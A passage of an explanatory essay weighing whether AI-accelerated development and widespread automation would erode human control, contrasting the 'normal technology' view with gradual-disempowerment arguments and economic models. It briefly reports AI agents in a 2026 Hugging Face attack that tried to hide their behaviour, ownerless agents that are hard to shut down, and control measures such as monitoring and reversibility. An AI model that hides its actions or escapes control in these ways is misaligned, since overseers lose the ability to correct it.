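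Audits are useful only if auditors can find problems and someone then has to act on them. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate one that it treats as its real policy. A company could pass an audit of the framework written for the law without changing how it develops models.

Congress may be more willing to act from January 2027, when Democrats are due to take control, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already have a bill before Congress to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, with companies still liable for harm even when they follow those rules. Some other proposals would stop states from passing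 their own laws on the subject.

### Who can slow the loop

Companies that build frontier models can stop using them for research at any time, and their managers can decide how much of the work people still do. Governments could require either step but so far have mostly asked for it. Everyone else depends on what the companies disclose. Customers can refuse to buy a model, but that does not stop its developer from using it internally.

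Nobody has yet traced a disaster to AI research that went too fast for people to follow. But AI-assisted AI development already moves quickly compared with the means of checking it. METR needed about 11 weeks to study Anthropic, which finished training two more models in roughly that time. The public learned of the doubled pace in November, after it had appeared in a year of internal results.

No remedy has restored a balance of control, because the proposals are new and the voluntary ones are small. Waiting periods need no scientific breakthrough, so developers could adopt them now. They would work much better if the law required them of every frontier developer and independent evaluators could see the training records. Otherwise, a company that waits 90 days gives less careful competitors that much time to get ahead.

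## Whether societies stay under human control if AI does most of the work

Waiting periods and audits would give people more time to find dangerous AI models, but would not address what happens if models do what their owners want and gradually take over most paid work. Some researchers expect people to stay in charge, because societies change slowly and controlling AI will become a large part of human work. Others expect people to lose influence even if AI systems always obey, because companies and governments will no longer need people.

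### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the more hopeful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed most of life while people and institutions stayed in control.

Researchers invent methods such as language models, companies turn them into products, and people adopt the products and reorganize their work around them. Methods can improve within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to take decades to reorganize their work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

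Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's futures to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of the software used decades-old statistical methods. The health software company Epic used a more complex method to detect sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Its tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

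Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. A model may be able to design an excellent factory, but it can't build one until somebody gives it money and contractors. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will gain power anyway, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from gaining that much power.

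Engineers have many ways to keep an AI program under human control. They can give it access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, stop it automatically at a set limit, or have a simpler and more reliable system check it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the firm to lose business to a less careful competitor.

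They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it, much as factory workers now program robots and monitor assembly lines. They think market forces will bring this about, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

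This is encouraging, but the public can see when a car crashes, whereas a company that slowly hands its decisions to software may have no accident to alert its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have the strongest reasons to hand over decisions quickly.

### Their response to the incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of their views after the attack on Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they write that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking. They now call for more investment in control and want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

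They still think the incidents support their main argument, because known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. This fairly describes how the attack ended. But the original essay relied on companies having good commercial reasons to control their AI, and OpenAI had those reasons and still took eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

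Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that an AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did. This does not refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests of this kind on the grounds that people often give to charity willingly. The result is still worrying, because an official can approve a harmful policy while believing that it serves everyone's interests, including her own.

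In a keynote talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan gave newer evidence that AI is hard to use without supervision. His team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. But if it fails unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, somebody has to check everything.

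Narayanan divides software engineers' work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product they can answer for. He estimates that writing code was about a third of the job. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, engineers would work 1.5 times as fast but would still be needed for the rest.

### Objections to the normal-technology view

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor most about how quickly people will adopt AI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its researchers argue that the pair studied the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine the speed of adoption. Hospitals may spend years considering a sepsis tool, but doctors can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The article cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which 51% of government employees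 used AI at least several times a week.

These surveys mostly measure whether people use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor are more interested in how much they use it. They cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could spend just a few minutes asking a chatbot to suggest tariffs for every country.

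The AI Futures Project also doubts that AI will always need decades to learn from the real world. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop, but some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. The delay may therefore reflect how inefficiently current AI learns, and the project expects AI to start improving itself enough to overcome such weaknesses within 2 to 10 years. AI companies need nobody's permission to use their own models, so slow adoption elsewhere would not delay this. Narayanan answers that a company could automate AI research and still have to wait for the outside world. Clinical trials, for example, often take 10 to 15 years.

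Other critics doubt that people could control AI as they control other machines. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, expects some agents to operate with no owner who can control them. He explains in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that to shut one down, people would have to trace the harm to it, find the computers it runs on, and have a way to force them off. The methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend work best when a responsible company runs the agent, and both accept that protecting against malicious users requires other defences.

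### How people could lose influence gradually

AI systems could also weaken people's control of society while obeying every instruction. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

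Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of American national income and pay for work at about 60%. If AI replaces workers, the money they would have earned goes to the owners of AI systems or to further AI activity, and firms have less reason to produce what everyone else wants.

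Competition could push even reluctant firms to let AI act without human approval, because waiting for approval would make them slower than their rivals. Students and employers might also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make people easier to replace. Wages could rise at first, while AI makes the remaining workers more productive, and collapse later, so a few years of rising wages would not show that the gains will last. In a mild version, people would become richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, while in a severe one, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

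The argument about culture is that AI might let harmful ideas survive without many human followers. Beliefs and customs have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas too. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and people spread it because it amused them, so it is weak evidence that culture can spread without people.

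Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Even dictators need police who are willing to obey. Officials can refuse an order or apply a rule leniently. Fear of revolt also gives rulers a reason to make concessions. AI could do much of the work of police and civil servants, and it could detect protests before they grow. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring the result or limiting what voters can decide.

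These institutions might not correct one another as people would normally expect. If wages fell, for instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would make people dependent on the government just as the government stopped depending on them. AI companies could meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying against the tax and persuading the public that it was a bad idea. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

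### When a government stops depending on workers

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year. At first, 80 come from taxes on people's pay and spending and 20 from taxes on companies. After AI takes over most work, 20 come from people and 80 from companies. If part of either group stops paying, the government loses that fraction of the group's contribution.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
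| Revenue from people's pay and spending | 80 | 20 |
| Revenue from companies | 20 | 80 |
| Loss if a quarter of workers strike or emigrate | 20 | 5 |
| Loss if a company that pays a quarter of company taxes leaves | 5 | 20 |

One large company would then have the bargaining power that a quarter of the workforce used to have. The workers could still vote, but it is unclear whether votes would be enough without this financial pressure.

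Countries that depend on oil provide some evidence. Kulveit and colleagues mention the theory of the "rentier state", which Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed in 1987. According to the theory, a government that earns its money from oil does not need to tax its citizens and can buy the loyalty of important groups. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that Ross had confused the effect of oil with that of other differences between countries. They followed countries over much longer periods and found that greater dependence on oil and minerals did not generally lead to dictatorship. In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found a harmful effect on democracy after the 1970s, when many governments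 took over their oil industries and began to keep more of the profits. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends largely on whether rulers receive the money directly.

Norway is the usual example of an oil state that stayed democratic. All adults could vote by 1913, and the country began producing oil in 1971. It saves its oil income in a public fund and aims to spend only the expected return. Norwegians still pay high taxes, so their government never stopped depending on its citizens. Botswana, which has relied heavily on diamonds, also held elections before the diamond income arrived, and its voters removed the ruling party in 2024 after 58 years. But early elections don't guarantee that a democracy will last. Venezuela had elected its governments since 1958 and later lost its democracy. In Kuwait, where citizens pay no income tax, the emir suspended the elected parliament in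 2024 for up to four years.

Alaska is a closer test of a government that pays its citizens instead of taxing them. It abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the following year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to it. Alaskans could still elect someone else, but their income from the fund depended on politicians' decisions in a way that wages do not.

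These cases suggest that democracies can survive on income that does not come from their citizens' work, especially if they were democratic before they had that income, which is reassuring for the many democracies now adopting AI. But oil revenue replaces only the taxes that citizens pay. Every oil state still needs people as soldiers, police, nurses and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace many of them too.

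### Whether people would resist

People may resist this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that in a real society, job losses and surveillance would also lead to strikes, organised movements against AI and perhaps violence, any of which could change how governments and companies use AI. His examples include the Luddites and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. Highly skilled workers may also be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

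Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control of companies. He therefore expects several paths instead of one global decline. He uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes politics so much that it redirects AI development, possibly before such AI exists.

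Kulveit and colleagues did consider revolt, but assumed that an AI-equipped state could prevent it. Jedlička is right that this assumption needs more support, because people would probably start to resist long before a government had such powers. But they might not win. The Luddites failed to keep the machines out, and Jedlička warns against assuming that societies will be as lucky as they have been before. Differences between countries could also hurt the more careful ones if the others gained a military or economic advantage. The timing of resistance may matter more than its strength, since a strike only works while an employer still needs the strikers.

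### Conditions for keeping influence

Economic models suggest when people would keep their bargaining power. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), treat work as a collection of tasks and assume that computers take over the simpler ones first. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation spreads faster than the economy accumulates capital, because too many workers then compete for the remaining tasks.

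The normal-technology view implicitly assumes that such tasks will always exist, including deciding what to build and answering for the result. These tasks could put workers in a strong position, like the minders in Victorian cotton mills. But they would protect many people only if they required many people. A law requiring a human signature on every loan would create few jobs if one employee could sign a thousand a day.

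Ownership could replace wages as a source of income. Suppose 90% of households receive 70% of all wages but only 15% of the income from capital, such as shares and property. If wages make up 60% of national income, these households receive

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 15% = 48%.

If AI reduces wages to 10% of national income, their share falls to about 20%. To stay at 48%, they would have to receive about 46% of the income from capital, three times their previous share. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, Basu wants governments to curb the concentration of wealth in large technology companies. A government could also buy company shares for the public, as Norway does, though citizens would then have to make sure that it kept managing them on their behalf.

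Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model the political side in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). They assume that a rich elite receives a share *θ* of national income, and that an uprising would destroy a share *μ* and divide the rest among ordinary citizens. Citizens receive 1 − *θ* if they accept the elite's rule and 1 − *μ* if they revolt, so revolt pays only if

*θ* > *μ*.

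Citizens can credibly threaten an uprising when the elite's share of income is larger than the share an uprising would destroy. The elite may then grant the vote to prevent one. AI could raise both shares. If the elite receives 50% of income and an uprising would destroy 40%, the threat is credible. If AI raised the elite's share to 90%, citizens would have more to gain from an uprising, but they would no longer have a credible threat if automated policing raised the share destroyed to 95%.

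The model is better at explaining why elites give people the vote than why people keep it. In an established democracy, judges, officials and rival parties can defend elections without anyone threatening a revolution. The model does show that growing inequality can make ordinary people angrier without making them more powerful.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Slow adoption would be evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecasts but not against gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. The more useful evidence is whether organisations still need people after adopting AI.

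| What to observe | If AI is a normal technology | If people are losing influence |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Firms take decades to reorganise, with people in charge | Firms with less human oversight take business from the rest |
| Jobs | Many people move into specifying and checking AI's work | Employment falls while output grows |
| Labour's share of income | Fairly stable | Falls and does not recover |
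| Automated decisions | People can overrule them and sometimes do | People may have the right to overrule them but rarely can in practice |

People can adopt AI quickly when they don't have to reorganise anything. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year, and a survey in which 62% of programmers already used it to help write code. But a lawyer who asks a chatbot to check a letter counts as a user even if her firm works as before. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan said the reorganising had not really started, even in software engineering.

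Programmers adopted AI early, so they should be among the first to lose their jobs if it replaces people. Narayanan says that he and Kapoor looked at layoffs that companies had blamed on AI and found that every company was under financial pressure. AI could still have been a cause, because a company short of money has more reason to replace staff with software.

Narayanan also notes that the number of translators has stayed roughly stable and that the number of radiologists has grown, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that AI would soon replace radiologists. But in their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor named translators and copywriters among the few occupations that had already seen substantial job losses. The total can stay stable despite such losses if other people enter the occupation.

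Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of American national income as remarkably stable, at around 60% for over a century. An official measure that covers only businesses outside farming fell to about 54% in 2025, its lowest since records began in 1947. Most of that decline happened before companies used generative AI, so it is not evidence that AI reduced labour's share, but it does show that the share can fall for a long time without anyone reversing it.

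Few statistics show how often people overrule automated decisions. He and colleagues found one indirect sign at a software company, where people reviewed a shrinking share of code changes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Companies could collect these figures now, while they are still small enough to check.

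An older case shows how automation can weaken people's position and how they can recover it. In the 2010s the Australian government used a computer program to estimate welfare recipients' earnings from their annual tax records and demand repayment of supposed debts. People who disagreed often had to find old payslips to prove the program wrong. The method was unlawful, and the government had used it to claim about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people by the time it abandoned the method in late 2019. These people had little economic power, yet they won with the help of lawyers, journalists and the courts. This is good evidence that rights can protect people the economy does not depend on, at least in a country where most voters and officials still work for a living.
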